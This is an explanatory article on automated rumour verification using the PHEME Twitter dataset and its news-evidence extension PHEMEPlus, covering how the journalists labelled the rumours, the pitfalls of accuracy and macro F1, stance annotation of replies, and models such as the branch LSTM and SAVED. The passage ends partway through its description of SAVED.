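# Rumour verification on social media: the PHEME dataset and its extension with news evidence

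## What rumour verification is and how systems are scored

Rumour verification is the task of deciding whether a rumour on social media is true, false or still unverified. A rumour here is a claim whose truth nobody had established when it first appeared. Journalists verify rumours by hand when news breaks, and researchers in natural language processing have spent more than a decade trying to automate the task.

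On 12 October 2014, a Twitter user posted that the AC Milan footballer Michael Essien had contracted Ebola. Essien later denied it, and journalists labelled the rumour false for PHEME, a widely used research dataset. A verification system is most useful if it reaches the same answer before the denial. It receives the tweet, possibly with the replies or any press coverage published by then, and labels the rumour true, false or unverified.

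PHEME holds rumours of this kind from nine news events of 2014 and 2015. For each rumour, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, collected a thread, which consists of the tweet that introduced the rumour (the source tweet) and its tree of replies. Dougrez-Lewis, Kochkina and colleagues (2022), in *PHEMEPlus*, took the rumours from the five largest events and added news articles, which they found by web search and restricted to about the date of the tweet. Replies show how readers reacted to a claim, but most of those readers had no better access to the facts than the person who posted it. An article may report the facts themselves. A system with only the thread can therefore use only the tweet's wording and readers' reactions, while a system with articles can in principle compare the claim with reporting, which is much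 closer to what a human fact checker does.

### What counts as a rumour

PHEME's creators follow older work in psychology that defines rumours as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". "Instrumentally relevant" means roughly that the claim matters to the people passing it on. For breaking news, PHEME's creators add that the story should look credible, be hard to check, and cause enough doubt or anxiety that people want to find out whether it is true. A rumour in this sense may turn out to be true, false or partly false, or may never be resolved. Some researchers instead define a rumour as false information, which is closer to what people mean by "just a rumour" in everyday speech. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field, cites two papers that do this and calls it a mistake.

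In PHEME-5, the version with the five large events, 1,008 of the 1,972 rumours turned out to be true. Defining "rumour" as "falsehood" would exclude these, about half of the collection, and leave nothing to verify, because every remaining rumour would be false by definition. The survey mentions an earlier dataset with this problem. It has more than 10,000 tweets about five rumours, all false, so nobody can use it to train or test a system that distinguishes true rumours from false ones.

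"Unverified" has two meanings here. Every rumour is, by definition, unverified when somebody posts it. As a label, "unverified" means that the journalists, working after the event, could neither confirm nor refute the claim. A system that labelled every new rumour "unverified" might fairly describe what the public knew at the time, but it would be wrong on 71% of PHEME-5. In this respect the task resembles forecasting. In RumourEval, a competition on such rumours that Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues (2017) describe in *SemEval-2017 Task 8*, systems had to predict the "anticipated veracity" of each one.

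### From detection to verification

The survey divides the handling of a rumour into four steps, the last of which is verification. A tweet from the siege of a Sydney café in December 2014, which Derczynski and colleagues print with its replies, can illustrate all four. Its author wrote that two gunmen and up to a dozen hostages were inside and that ISIS flags were on display.

A rumour detection system labels each post in a stream as a rumour or a non-rumour. The Sydney tweet would count as a rumour if it was unconfirmed when it appeared, whether it later proved true or false. Designers can leave detection out when they know the rumour in advance, as with the long-running claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, but they usually need it for breaking news because the names and details are new each time.

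Rumour tracking means gathering the posts that discuss a rumour and discarding those that merely share its keywords. *All-in-one* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018) describes tracking for PHEME as simply collecting the replies to the source tweet, with no classification.

Stance classification labels each of those replies by its attitude to the rumour, as support, deny, query or comment. Under the Sydney tweet, one user denied that the flags were ISIS flags, another asked how the author knew, and a third posted a link to more coverage, which counts as a comment. The label records only the attitude expressed in the reply, so a reply that wrongly disputes a true rumour is still labelled "deny".

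In the final step, rumour verification, a system estimates whether the rumour is true, using the posts, their stances if it has them, and any outside sources its designers allow. Most verification research skips the earlier steps and assumes that somebody has already identified the rumours, as the survey points out. Researchers normally use PHEME this way too, relying on the rumours that journalists identified. A good verification score therefore doesn't show how well the same system would handle a raw stream of tweets, most of which contain no rumour.

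Detection and verification are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use PHEME for both. Alongside its 1,972 rumours, PHEME-5 has 3,830 threads that the journalists judged to be non-rumours. These have no veracity label, and *ISBC* (2026), a paper on representing texts as sparse binary codes, gives them a "not applicable" code. It also merges the two layers of labels into a single four-way task (non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour). *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) uses PHEME for detection only. Always answering "non-rumour" would be right on 66% of the PHEME-5 threads, whereas the best constant answer in verification is right on 51% of the rumours. An accuracy figure "on PHEME" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task it measures. Titles don't always make this clear, since the survey found work under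 the heading of "rumour detection" that judged whether posts were true.

### Rumours and claims written for a test

Much research on automated fact-checking uses claims written for the purpose. A prominent example is the FEVER dataset, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from Wikipedia. Annotators turned sentences from its articles into short claims, then altered many of these by negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. FEVER contains 185,445 claims, far more than the number of rumours in PHEME.

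FEVER's three labels look like PHEME's but have different meanings. A FEVER label records how a claim relates to one fixed text, Wikipedia, and NotEnoughInfo means that Wikipedia leaves the claim open. For example, Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was a Wikipedia sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because she could hold both citizenships. PHEME's journalists searched for any official statement or other trustworthy source that had settled the matter, and "unverified" means that they found none.

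FEVER's evidence is a snapshot of Wikipedia from June 2017, and nothing about a claim changes while a system works on it. With a breaking rumour, the decisive evidence may not exist yet. FEVER's claims are also short, averaging 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and each concerns a single fact. Tweets come with hashtags, typos and loose grammar, and often make several statements at once. The Sydney tweet, for example, is about gunmen, hostages and flags, and one veracity label would have to cover all three. In *RumourEval 2019*, the proposal for a second round of the competition, Gorrell, Bontcheva and colleagues (2018) considered FEVER's partly generated claims unsuitable for training rumour verification systems.

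Scoring also differs between FEVER and PHEME. FEVER's test set has 3,333 claims under each label, so random guessing gets a third of the labels right and plain accuracy is easy to interpret. PHEME's label proportions depend on the events it covers, which makes accuracy harder to interpret. For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues also require the correct evidence for Supported and Refuted claims.

### Accuracy, F1 and the system that always says "true"

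Suppose a system has given a label to each of the 1,972 rumours in PHEME-5, of which 1,008 are true, 393 false and 571 unverified. Accuracy is the share of rumours on which its answer matches the journalists' label. The other common measures start from one label at a time:

- Precision for "false" is the share of the system's "false" answers that are correct.
- Recall for "false" is the share of the 393 false rumours that the system called false.
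- F1 for "false" is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives F1 in two equivalent forms:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers with the label}}{\text{answers with the label} + \text{rumours with the label}}$$

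Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the three labels' F1 scores, and balanced accuracy, in its usual form, is the unweighted mean of the three labels' recalls.

A system that always answers "true" gets 1,008 of 1,972 rumours right, an accuracy of 51.1%. For the label "true", its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.511, so F1 is 2 × 1,008 / (1,972 + 1,008), or 0.676. It never answers "false" or "unverified", so F1 for each of those labels is 0. Macro F1 is therefore 0.676 / 3, or about 0.226. Kochkina and colleagues report the same accuracy and macro F1 for this baseline. They consider macro F1 more important because a useful system has to recognise every label, especially "false".

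The table sets this system beside some other invented ones. All but the last ignore their input.

| System | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | 0.511 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Always "unverified" | 0.290 | 0.150 | 0.333 |
| Always "false" | 0.199 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Random answers in the dataset's own proportions (on average) | 0.385 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Right on half the rumours under each label, errors split evenly | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.500 |

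The last system has slightly lower accuracy than the one that always predicts "true", but its macro F1 is more than twice as high. Anyone who wanted to catch false rumours would surely prefer it.

The random system ignores its input, yet its macro F1 is 0.333, well above 0.226. Opitz shows that with *n* labels and a large dataset, 1/*n* is the highest expected macro F1 for a system that ignores its input, and that such a system reaches it only by assigning each label as often as the label occurs. So 0.226 is a rather low baseline and a third is a better one, although reaching a third by guessing requires knowing the label proportions, which would be unknown for a new event. Every system that ignores its input has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/*n*.

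Opitz points out that precision for one label depends on how common the others are, so the common justification for macro F1, that it treats all labels equally, is only partly right. The last system in the table has a recall of 0.5 for every label, but its precision for "false" is only 0.33. It wrongly labels 252 of the many true rumours false, and these alone outnumber the 197 false rumours it catches. If the three labels were equally common, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.5 and a macro F1 of 0.5, while balanced accuracy would not change. Comparing macro F1 across subsets of PHEME therefore needs care, because its events have very different mixes of labels.

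Researchers compute "macro F1" in two ways. Some average the F1 scores of the individual labels, while others average precision and recall over the labels and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that the second method can give overly high scores to systems that lean heavily towards some labels, and they recommend the first. The always-"true" baseline scores 0.226 under both methods (counting the precision of an unused label as 0), so it can't show which one a paper used. In most rows of Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues' results for PHEMEPlus, the macro score is the average of the three per-label scores, so they evidently used the recommended method.

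Another limitation of accuracy and balanced accuracy is that calling a false rumour true lowers the score as much as calling it unverified, although the first error is worse for a newsroom. To account for uncertainty, RumourEval's organisers asked systems to answer "true" or "false" with a confidence between 0 and 1, and to give a confidence of 0 for any rumour they could not verify. Gorrell and colleagues proposed scoring confidence separately from accuracy because it could help in deciding which rumours to pass to a human reviewer.

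Other researchers leave out the unverified rumours, which changes every baseline score. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) keeps only true and false claims for its main task, and reports macro F1 together with balanced accuracy because its labels are uneven. Dropping the 571 unverified rumours from the whole of PHEME-5 would raise the accuracy of a system that always answers "true" from 51% to 72%, its macro F1 from 0.226 to 0.418, and its balanced accuracy from a third to a half.

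## How PHEME was collected and labelled

A score on PHEME measures how often a system's answers match the labels chosen by a team of journalists at swissinfo.ch, a Swiss news organisation. Swissinfo.ch was one of nine partners in the EU-funded research project PHEME, which gave the dataset its name. Researchers at the University of Warwick, another partner, collected the tweets and built the labelling software. The journalists decided which tweets carried rumours and how each rumour had turned out. They spent several months tracking stories online and checking claims, according to the project's website (PHEME, 2016).

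### From the live stream to a story

Earlier researchers mostly collected rumours they already knew about. For example, they could search Twitter for "London Eye" and "fire" to study the 2011 rumour that the London Eye was on fire. This method finds plenty of tweets, but only about rumours that somebody has already identified. PHEME's creators also wanted obscure rumours, so for breaking news they collected tweets about the whole event and had journalists read them in chronological order.

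They first tried this on the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, which began after a police officer shot dead Michael Brown, an 18-year-old African American, on 9 August 2014. *Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) gives figures for each step, so readers can follow a single tweet through the process, such as one from 15 August claiming that Brown had been involved in a robbery.

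The researchers tracked the hashtag #ferguson on Twitter's live stream from 9 to 25 August and collected more than 8.7 million tweets. They kept only English tweets with at least 100 retweets, because they reasoned that a statement becomes a rumour only once many people pass it on. This left 12,595 source tweets. The journalists read only the 1,185 from four eventful days (9, 10, 13 and 15 August).

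A journalist then saw the tweet in a timeline and marked it as a rumour or a non-rumour. If the tweet alone gave too little context, the journalist could click a button beside it to read the replies. A system that detects rumours from replies may therefore be using some of the same material as the people who labelled them. The journalist also assigned each rumour to a story with a descriptive title. Annotating a rumour took 31.8 seconds on average, sometimes including a web search, and annotating a non-rumour took 20.7 seconds. The robbery story became the largest of the 42 Ferguson stories, with 89 source tweets. Others had only one, such as the claim that the Pentagon had supplied the county police with military-grade weapons. In total, the journalists marked 291 tweets as rumours, 241 of them from 15 August.

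The project collected eight more events. Four were breaking news like Ferguson: the shootings on Parliament Hill in Ottawa (October 2014), the siege of a Lindt café in Sydney (December 2014), the attack on the satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo in Paris (January 2015) and the crash of a Germanwings airliner in the French Alps (March 2015). The remaining four each grew out of a rumour that the team knew about before it started collecting. One was Essien's supposed Ebola infection. The others were:

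- that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto on the night of 3 November 2014;
- that the Museum of Fine Arts in Bern would accept the art collection of Cornelius Gurlitt, the son of a Nazi-era art dealer (November 2014);
- that Vladimir Putin, who did not appear in public for ten days in March 2015, was ill, dead or facing a coup.

The retweet threshold varied with the size of the event. It was 100 for Ferguson, Ottawa, Sydney and Charlie Hebdo, 25 for Germanwings, where the team wanted enough tweets in German, and 2 for the four rumours known beforehand. For the large events, PHEME therefore contains only claims that had already spread widely, and a system's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would handle claims that few people have seen. The number of rumours below the threshold is unknown. In the Ferguson pilot, 27.4% of tweets with at least 250 retweets were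 rumours, compared with 24.6% of those with at least 100. The researchers took this slight decline to mean that 100 was a suitable cut-off, but they labelled nothing below it.

The journalists could not read every tweet above the threshold. They labelled about 7,500 of roughly 25,000 source tweets across the nine events, according to a project report by Zubiaga, Tolmie and colleagues (2015), *Qualitative Analysis of Rumours, Sources, and Diffusers across Media and Languages*. Most of the unread tweets were about Ferguson and Germanwings.

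### Verdicts, resolving tweets and replies

After deciding which tweets carried rumours and which story each belonged to, the journalists investigated each story on the web, in news media and on social media. If they found that somebody had proved or debunked it, they marked it as true or false. They also attached links to coverage elsewhere on the web and noted whether each page supported the rumour, denied it or merely observed it. The journalists therefore had outside evidence that most systems later trained on PHEME did not have. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues point out that the original dataset lacks even the pages that Twitter users linked to in their tweets.

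For true and false stories, the journalists looked for a resolving tweet. The project report calls this the "turnaround" and defines it as the first tweet in the story's timeline that clearly confirms or discredits the rumour, backed by a reputable source or strong evidence. Many stories have none, because the proof appeared weeks later or somewhere other than Twitter. Zubiaga and colleagues analysed a sample of 330 threads in their 2016 paper. Of these, 227 had a true or false outcome, and the journalists found a resolving tweet for 129 of those 227.

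Resolving tweets can be used to test explanations of a rumour classifier's output, as well as to date a rumour. *CMA-R* (2024) picks out the source tweets that most influenced a classifier's verdict on a story and checks whether they match the tweet that the journalists considered critical.

Twitter offered no way to download a conversation, so the researchers used a separate script to collect the replies. It scraped all the web pages of responses to each source tweet, then did the same for the replies to those responses until it had the whole tree. It found 32,154 replies for the 2,695 rumours, or about 12 per rumour.

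### Reconciling the versions

Papers on PHEME give at least five different totals for its rumours. Four of them belong to these versions:

| Version | Events | Rumour threads | True | False | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the journalists marked as a rumour | 9 | 2,695 | – | – | – |
| Sample with annotated replies (June 2016) | 9 | 330 | 159 | 68 | 103 |
| PHEME-5 (October 2016, veracity labels added in 2018) | 5 | 1,972 | 1,008 | 393 | 571 |
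| PHEME-9 (2018) | 9 | 2,402 | 1,067 | 638 | 697 |

The 2,695 threads fall into 250 stories. The project could not afford to annotate the replies in every thread, so it sampled 330 threads and paid crowd workers to label every tweet in them. PHEME (2016) announced the release of this sample, which has 297 threads in English and 33 in German.

In October of the same year, Zubiaga, Wong Sak Hoi and colleagues (2016) released the five large events as *PHEME dataset of rumours and non-rumours*, for research on rumour detection. Each event has one folder for rumours and another for non-rumours, and each thread has its own folder inside. The next release, *PHEME dataset for Rumour Detection and Veracity Classification* (Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga, 2018), covers all nine events and adds a file with the rumour's veracity to every thread's folder.

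PHEME-9 has 293 fewer rumours than the journalists originally marked. Gurlitt has 129 fewer and Germanwings 94 fewer, together three quarters of the difference. Both events especially interested German speakers, and the original collection had 235 threads in German or French, so the later releases probably kept only the English threads. That would leave 58 missing threads unexplained, in small numbers across the events.

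*Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) gives the fifth total, 2,410 threads, with one more false rumour and seven more unverified ones than PHEME-9. Two papers that use "all nine events" may therefore have used slightly different data, though eight threads can hardly change a result.

Overlap between the versions could matter more. Kochkina and colleagues note that the part of PHEME-9 with stance labels consists of the threads used in RumourEval. RumourEval's training and development sets contain 297 threads, the same as the number of English threads in the 330-thread sample, so the sample and PHEME-9 very likely share them. *CMA-R* trains a classifier on the 2018 release, tests it on an earlier release with story labels, apparently the 330-thread sample, and reports that the two have no source tweets in common. Given the counts, that seems unlikely unless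 someone removed the shared threads first. Anyone who combines the releases should check for duplicates.

### How the labels differ between events

Kochkina and colleagues give the labels by event. The last column of the table shows how many stories the journalists originally found for each event.

| Event | True | False | Unverified | All rumours | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney siege | 382 | 86 | 54 | 522 | 61 |
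| Ottawa shooting | 329 | 72 | 69 | 470 | 51 |
| Charlie Hebdo | 193 | 116 | 149 | 458 | 61 |
| Ferguson | 10 | 8 | 266 | 284 | 42 |
| Germanwings crash | 94 | 111 | 33 | 238 | 19 |
| PHEME-5 | 1,008 | 393 | 571 | 1,972 | 234 |

Ferguson is the outlier because 266 of its 284 rumours are unverified, almost half of all the unverified rumours in PHEME-5. Without Ferguson, the share of unverified rumours would fall from 29% to 18%. In both Sydney and Ottawa, at least 70% of the rumours are true. Germanwings is the only large event with more false rumours than true ones.

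The labels in the four smaller events are even more lopsided. Of the 229 Prince rumours, 222 are false and none is true. All 14 Essien rumours are false, 59 of the 61 Gurlitt rumours are true, and 117 of the 126 Putin rumours are unverified. False rumours are scarce, and PHEME-9 adds 245 to those in PHEME-5, but nine tenths of the additions are about a single Prince concert.

Every thread in a story has the same label, so the 1,972 labels in PHEME-5 come from roughly 234 verdicts, one per story. If the journalists misjudged a story with 80 threads, all 80 labels are wrong. Similarly, a system that labels 80 threads from one story correctly may have got only one fact right.

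### What "true", "false" and "unverified" mean

The journalists began labelling only after a consensus had emerged about the facts of the event. To decide whether a tweet was a rumour, they therefore had to judge with hindsight what had been uncertain when its author posted it.

The annotators seem to have applied the label "rumour" broadly. In the project report, one example of a true rumour is a news outlet's tweet with photos taken from an eyewitness video of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The replies express horror or discuss the victim, and none questions the photos. Some of PHEME's true rumours are thus closer to early news reporting than to what most people would call a rumour.

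In the report, a rumour counts as true if reputable sources or strong evidence eventually proved it. False rumours include both honest mistakes and deliberate deception. The project had planned to separate the two, but gave up because even human annotators could rarely tell what an author intended. PHEME's false rumours therefore cannot be assumed to be disinformation.

"Unverified" is less clearly defined, because Zubiaga and colleagues explain it in two ways. They define it as the label for rumours that remain unresolved "despite the best efforts of journalists or other professionals". In their account of the labelling, however, the journalists could mark a story only as true or false, and a story with neither mark counted as unverified "to the best of our knowledge". Derczynski and colleagues likewise describe "unverified" in RumourEval as the label for stories the journalists could not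 mark as true or false. In practice, then, "unverified" was the default label, and it covers both stories that nobody could settle and stories whose outcome the journalists failed to find.

One can test this with the Ferguson counts. In the pilot, 89 threads belonged to the robbery story and 26 to a story that the police were about to name the officer who had shot Brown. PHEME-5 contains seven fewer Ferguson rumours than the pilot, so it must still include at least 82 of the robbery threads and at least 19 of the threads about the officer's name. Only 10 Ferguson rumours are labelled true and 8 false, so if all the threads in a story share its label, both stories must be labelled unverified. That seems reasonable for the robbery, about which people were still speculating. It is stranger for the officer's name, because the police either released it soon afterwards or did not, and a journalist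 working later could presumably have looked this up.

The label also depends on whom the journalists believed. Essien denied having Ebola, and the rumour is labelled false. Putin reappeared on the eleventh day and denied that he had been ill, yet nearly all the rumours about his absence are labelled unverified. The difference is reasonable, because a footballer's denial of an infection is easy to believe, whereas a president has obvious motives to deny an illness or a palace coup. But to reproduce both labels, a system would need to weigh sources much as the journalists did.

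PHEME also does not indicate when the public could have known the outcome for 98 of the threads labelled true or false, because these threads have no resolving tweet. In the timelines that Zubiaga and colleagues draw in their 2016 paper, a rumour stays unverified until its resolving tweet appears and is true or false from then on, so these 98 threads remain unverified to the end.

### When the story's label does not fit the tweet

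The journalists judged whole stories, but a system normally receives a single thread and has to predict the label in that thread's folder. *CMA-R* accordingly describes the 2018 release as labelled by source tweet and the earlier one as labelled by story, but both sets of labels appear to come from the same judgements. Kochkina and colleagues attribute their labels to the journalists of the 2016 paper, and that paper counts threads as true, false or unverified according to their story. Neither the 2016 paper nor the project report describes anyone checking whether a story's verdict fitted each tweet.

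The story's label does not fit a tweet that denies a false story. A tweet saying that Prince would not be playing in Toronto would be right, but it would inherit the label "false" from the story it denies. In the 2016 paper, Zubiaga and colleagues call a source tweet accurate if it supports a true rumour or denies a false one, and they found that 23% of the retweets in the Prince event were of accurate tweets. The event has no true rumours, so these tweets must have been denials. A system that checked such a tweet's own statement would answer "true" and be marked wrong.

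Denials are probably a small part of PHEME. Most source tweets in the 330-thread sample support the rumour, and none denies a false rumour before its resolving tweet appears. The problem therefore mainly affects corrections people posted after the facts were out. Those are also the tweets that agree best with news reports, so a system that compares tweets with articles is particularly likely to be marked wrong on them.

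PHEME has no label for tweets that are partly true, and the software recorded only one story for each tweet. For example, the Sydney tweet reported two gunmen, up to a dozen hostages and ISIS flags. It was right that an armed siege was under way but wrong about both numbers. According to the 2016 paper, one gunman held 18 people. The tweet's label depends on which story the journalists assigned it to. A story about hostages in the café would make the tweet true, and one about ISIS flags might make it false. Whichever story they chose, the label does not cover the tweet's other statements.

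The truth of some claims changes during the day. "The hostages are still inside" can be true at noon and false by evening, but PHEME cannot record this because each story has a single label with no period of validity. The 2016 paper refers to what was "ultimately" proven, which suggests that the label depends on the final state of affairs.

In a contrasting example from the Ottawa shootings, a tweet cited the New York Times as reporting that the soldier shot there had died. Replies objected that Canadian television was reporting him alive, and one suggested that the tweet's author had confused him with a soldier killed earlier in Quebec. In the project report, Zubiaga and colleagues present this as a false rumour that arose from a confusion of events. But the soldier did die, and the 2016 paper gives his death on 22 October as the outcome of the shootings. The journalists may have judged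 the claim by the facts when it was posted, or objected to the mistaken source. Either would be defensible, but a system using the next morning's newspapers could reasonably label the claim "true".

### Whether the journalists agreed with each other

The labelling left much room for judgement, but nobody appears to have measured how often two journalists working separately would reach the same verdict. To improve the labels, the journalists in the Ferguson pilot discussed the tweets with one another as they worked. This probably prevented some mistakes, but the team produced only one shared set of labels, so there are no independent judgements to compare.

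The agreement figures in the project's publications are for annotations of the wording of tweets, such as whether a reply supports the rumour and how certain its author sounds, and not for the veracity labels. Individual crowd workers agreed with the majority 62.3% of the time, and agreement between two members of the project was 78.57%. In their survey, Zubiaga and colleagues consider crowd workers unsuitable for judging veracity, which requires expertise and a careful look at outside evidence.

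Kochkina and colleagues come closest to measuring how reliable the labels are. One of them, who was not a journalist, relabelled the rumours for veracity. On stories from the five largest events, these labels matched the journalists' in 60 to 65% of cases. Answering "true" every time would match 51% of the threads in PHEME-5, although the figure for stories may differ. This low agreement could mean that the task requires a journalist's training, which is how Kochkina and colleagues interpret it. It could equally mean that many of the stories allow more than one reasonable verdict, in which case a second journalist would have disagreed as well.

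## What the replies reveal about a rumour

Researchers turned to replies first mainly because replies come with the tweet, so nobody has to search for them. They also begin to arrive within minutes, when there may be no news article to find. Researchers had reason to think replies would help, too. Kochkina and colleagues cite several studies in which rumours that drew more denials and questions were more likely to prove false. If that held in general, a system could detect a false claim from readers' doubts without any other information about the event.

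Earlier studies disagreed about how well Twitter users recognise falsehoods. Zubiaga and colleagues cite a study of the 2010 earthquake in Chile, which found that about as many tweets debunked false rumours as supported them. Another team studied three false rumours that spread after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings and found 44, 18 and 5 supporting tweets for each debunking one. Zubiaga and colleagues built PHEME to cover more events and to separate what people wrote before a rumour was resolved from what they wrote afterwards.

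### How crowd workers labelled the tweets

To do this they needed a label for every tweet in a thread. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Crowdsourcing the Annotation of Rumourous Conversations in Social Media*, tested a labelling scheme on eight threads, and the project then applied it to all 4,842 tweets in the 330-thread sample. Crowd workers judged whether each tweet supported the rumour, how certain its author sounded, and what evidence the author gave, such as a link, a picture, a quotation or an eyewitness account. They didn't judge certainty or evidence for replies that merely commented. Workers saw each tweet, the tweet it answered, the source tweet and the story's title, but not the whole thread.

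The team converted each reply's agreement with the source tweet into a stance towards the rumour, so a reply that agrees with one of the few source tweets denying a rumour counts as a denial.

233 workers made 68,247 judgements, and the majority decided each label. Overall agreement with the majority was 62.3%, which overstates agreement between workers because each judgement also counts towards the majority it is compared with. For stance, agreement was 81.1% on source tweets but only 62.2% on replies, so a system trained on these stance labels learns from fairly noisy examples.

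Most replies have little to do with whether the rumour is true. *Stance Classification in Rumours as a Sequential Task Exploiting the Tree Structure* (Zubiaga, Kochkina and colleagues, 2016) reports that, of the 4,519 tweets in the English threads, 64.3% are comments, 20.1% support the rumour, 7.9% query it and 7.6% deny it. Denials are the rarest label, although they ought to be the best clue that a rumour is false.

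### What people believed before the facts were out

The median true rumour took about 2 hours to resolve, while the median false one took over 14. Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that this is because disproving a claim is harder than confirming it. PHEME's true rumours also include early news reports, which are quick to confirm and may contribute to the gap. The medians cover only rumours with a resolving tweet, which come from just 41 stories in the sample. Still, a gap this large suggests that when a rumour is false, readers spend much longer with little to rely on except each other.

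Before a rumour is resolved, people's reactions on Twitter are a poor guide to whether it is true. Zubiaga and colleagues compared supporting tweets with denials, counting queries as denials and leaving out comments. Support was more common than denial for both true and false rumours until a tweet confirmed or debunked them. Denials were more common only for false rumours, after the debunking tweet had appeared.

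Before rumours were resolved, the median "support ratio" was 0.156 for true rumours and 0.067 for false ones, a small but statistically significant difference. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the 2016 paper defines the ratio as support divided by support plus denials, which can never be negative, yet reports a median of −0.07 for false rumours after resolution. The figures must come from another formula, perhaps one that subtracts denials from support.

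The number of supporting replies is also unclear. The English threads contain 910 supporting tweets, but most of the 297 source tweets support the rumour they introduce. If all of them did, only 613 supporting replies would remain, against about 700 that deny or query the rumour. Over the full course of these threads, people replying therefore expressed doubt at least as often as support.

The other two annotations don't separate true from false any better. Before resolution, the median share of tweets that sounded fully certain was 0.618 for false rumours and 0.575 for true ones, and the median share offering evidence was 0.894 for false rumours and 0.853 for true ones. Reputation doesn't help much either, because users with many more followers than accounts they follow tended to support rumours whatever the outcome. Of the 42 most extreme cases, 38 were news organisations.

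### From a thread to a prediction

A simple way to use replies is to count their stances. NileTMRG, a leading system in RumourEval 2017, used the shares of supporting, denying and querying tweets in the thread, along with the words of the source tweet and whether it had a link or hashtag. But a system working on a new rumour has to label the stances itself, and denials are hard to recognise. The best classifier in *Stance Classification in Rumours* found only 22 of 343 denials and labelled 260 as comments, which often contain negative words too.

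Counting also discards the order of the conversation. The branch LSTM of Kochkina and colleagues keeps some of it. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. The method has six steps:

1. Delete everything except letters from each tweet, convert it to lower case and split it into words.
2. Replace each word with a list of 300 numbers that reflects how people use it, and average these lists to get one vector per tweet. The word vectors come from earlier training on Google News.
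3. Cut the thread into branches. Each branch runs from the source tweet down to a reply that nobody answered.
4. Feed each branch to the LSTM, one tweet at a time.
5. Pass the LSTM's final output through further layers, which produce a probability for each of "true", "false" and "unverified".
6. Let each branch vote for its most probable label, and give the thread the label with the most votes.

In step 4, the network updates its memory $C_t$ and output $h_t$ after tweet $t$. Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020), in *VRoC*, give the standard equations:

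$$C_t = f_t * C_{t-1} + i_t * \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is candidate new content, which the network computes from the current tweet and its previous output. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have values between 0 and 1 and control, respectively, how much old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the result passes to the output. Because of this memory, the same reply can have a different effect after a question than after a statement.

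For example, the Sydney tweet about gunmen, hostages and ISIS flags has five replies in the thread that Derczynski and colleagues print. Four answer the source tweet directly and one answers another reply, so the thread has four branches. The probabilities below are invented.

| Branch, after the source tweet | True | False | Unverified | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A denial that these are ISIS flags | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | False |
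| A question about how the author knows, then a reply that she can't, because it isn't one | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | False |
| A link to more coverage | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | True |
| A ruder question about whether she has confirmed it | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Unverified |

"False" wins with two votes. Averaging the probabilities would have favoured "true", by 0.40 to 0.31, because votes count equally however confident the predictions are. Each branch gets one vote, so a side argument that splits into many branches can outvote the rest of the thread. The objections in this example concern only the flags, so "false" would be wrong if the tweet's label came from a story about the hostages.

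Preparing the text also loses information. Averaging the word vectors discards word order within a tweet, and deleting every character except letters removes question marks, which *Stance Classification in Rumours* describes as highly indicative of queries.

### Learning three tasks together

During training, the system compares its predictions with the journalists' labels and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Every branch serves as a training example with its thread's label. Kochkina and colleagues' multi-task version trains the same LSTM on stance and rumour detection as well, with separate final layers for each task. It minimises the sum of three errors:

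$$L = L_{\text{veracity}} + L_{\text{stance}} + L_{\text{detection}}$$

The network predicts stance after every tweet, and predicts the detection and verification labels at the end of the branch. The stance term of the loss is zero for threads without stance labels. Learning to recognise a denial, for example, is meant to lead the shared network to represent features that also help with verification. The detection task lets the network learn from non-rumours as well.

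On PHEME-5 with leave-one-event-out testing, the branch LSTM trained only on verification had a macro F1 of 0.336, barely above the 0.333 expected from guessing labels at random in the dataset's proportions. Also training it on stance raised the score to 0.376, training it on detection instead raised it to 0.373, and adding both tasks raised it to 0.396. Since detection helped almost as much as stance, part of the improvement may come from more training data.

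### SAVED and VRoC

Two later systems scored higher. Both use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a text into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the text from them.

*Learning Disentangled Latent Topics for Twitter Rumour Veracity Classification* (Dougrez-Lewis, Liakata and colleagues, 2021) presents SAVED, a system designed to separate what people say from how they say it, because events differ in their facts but people may react to them in similar ways. SAVED compresses replies into two sets of numbers, and training makes one set useful for predicting stance and the other useless for it. The system uses what it learned about stance-related words to represent every tweet in the thread. It usually gives the source tweet the most weight, direct replies less and deeper replies the least.

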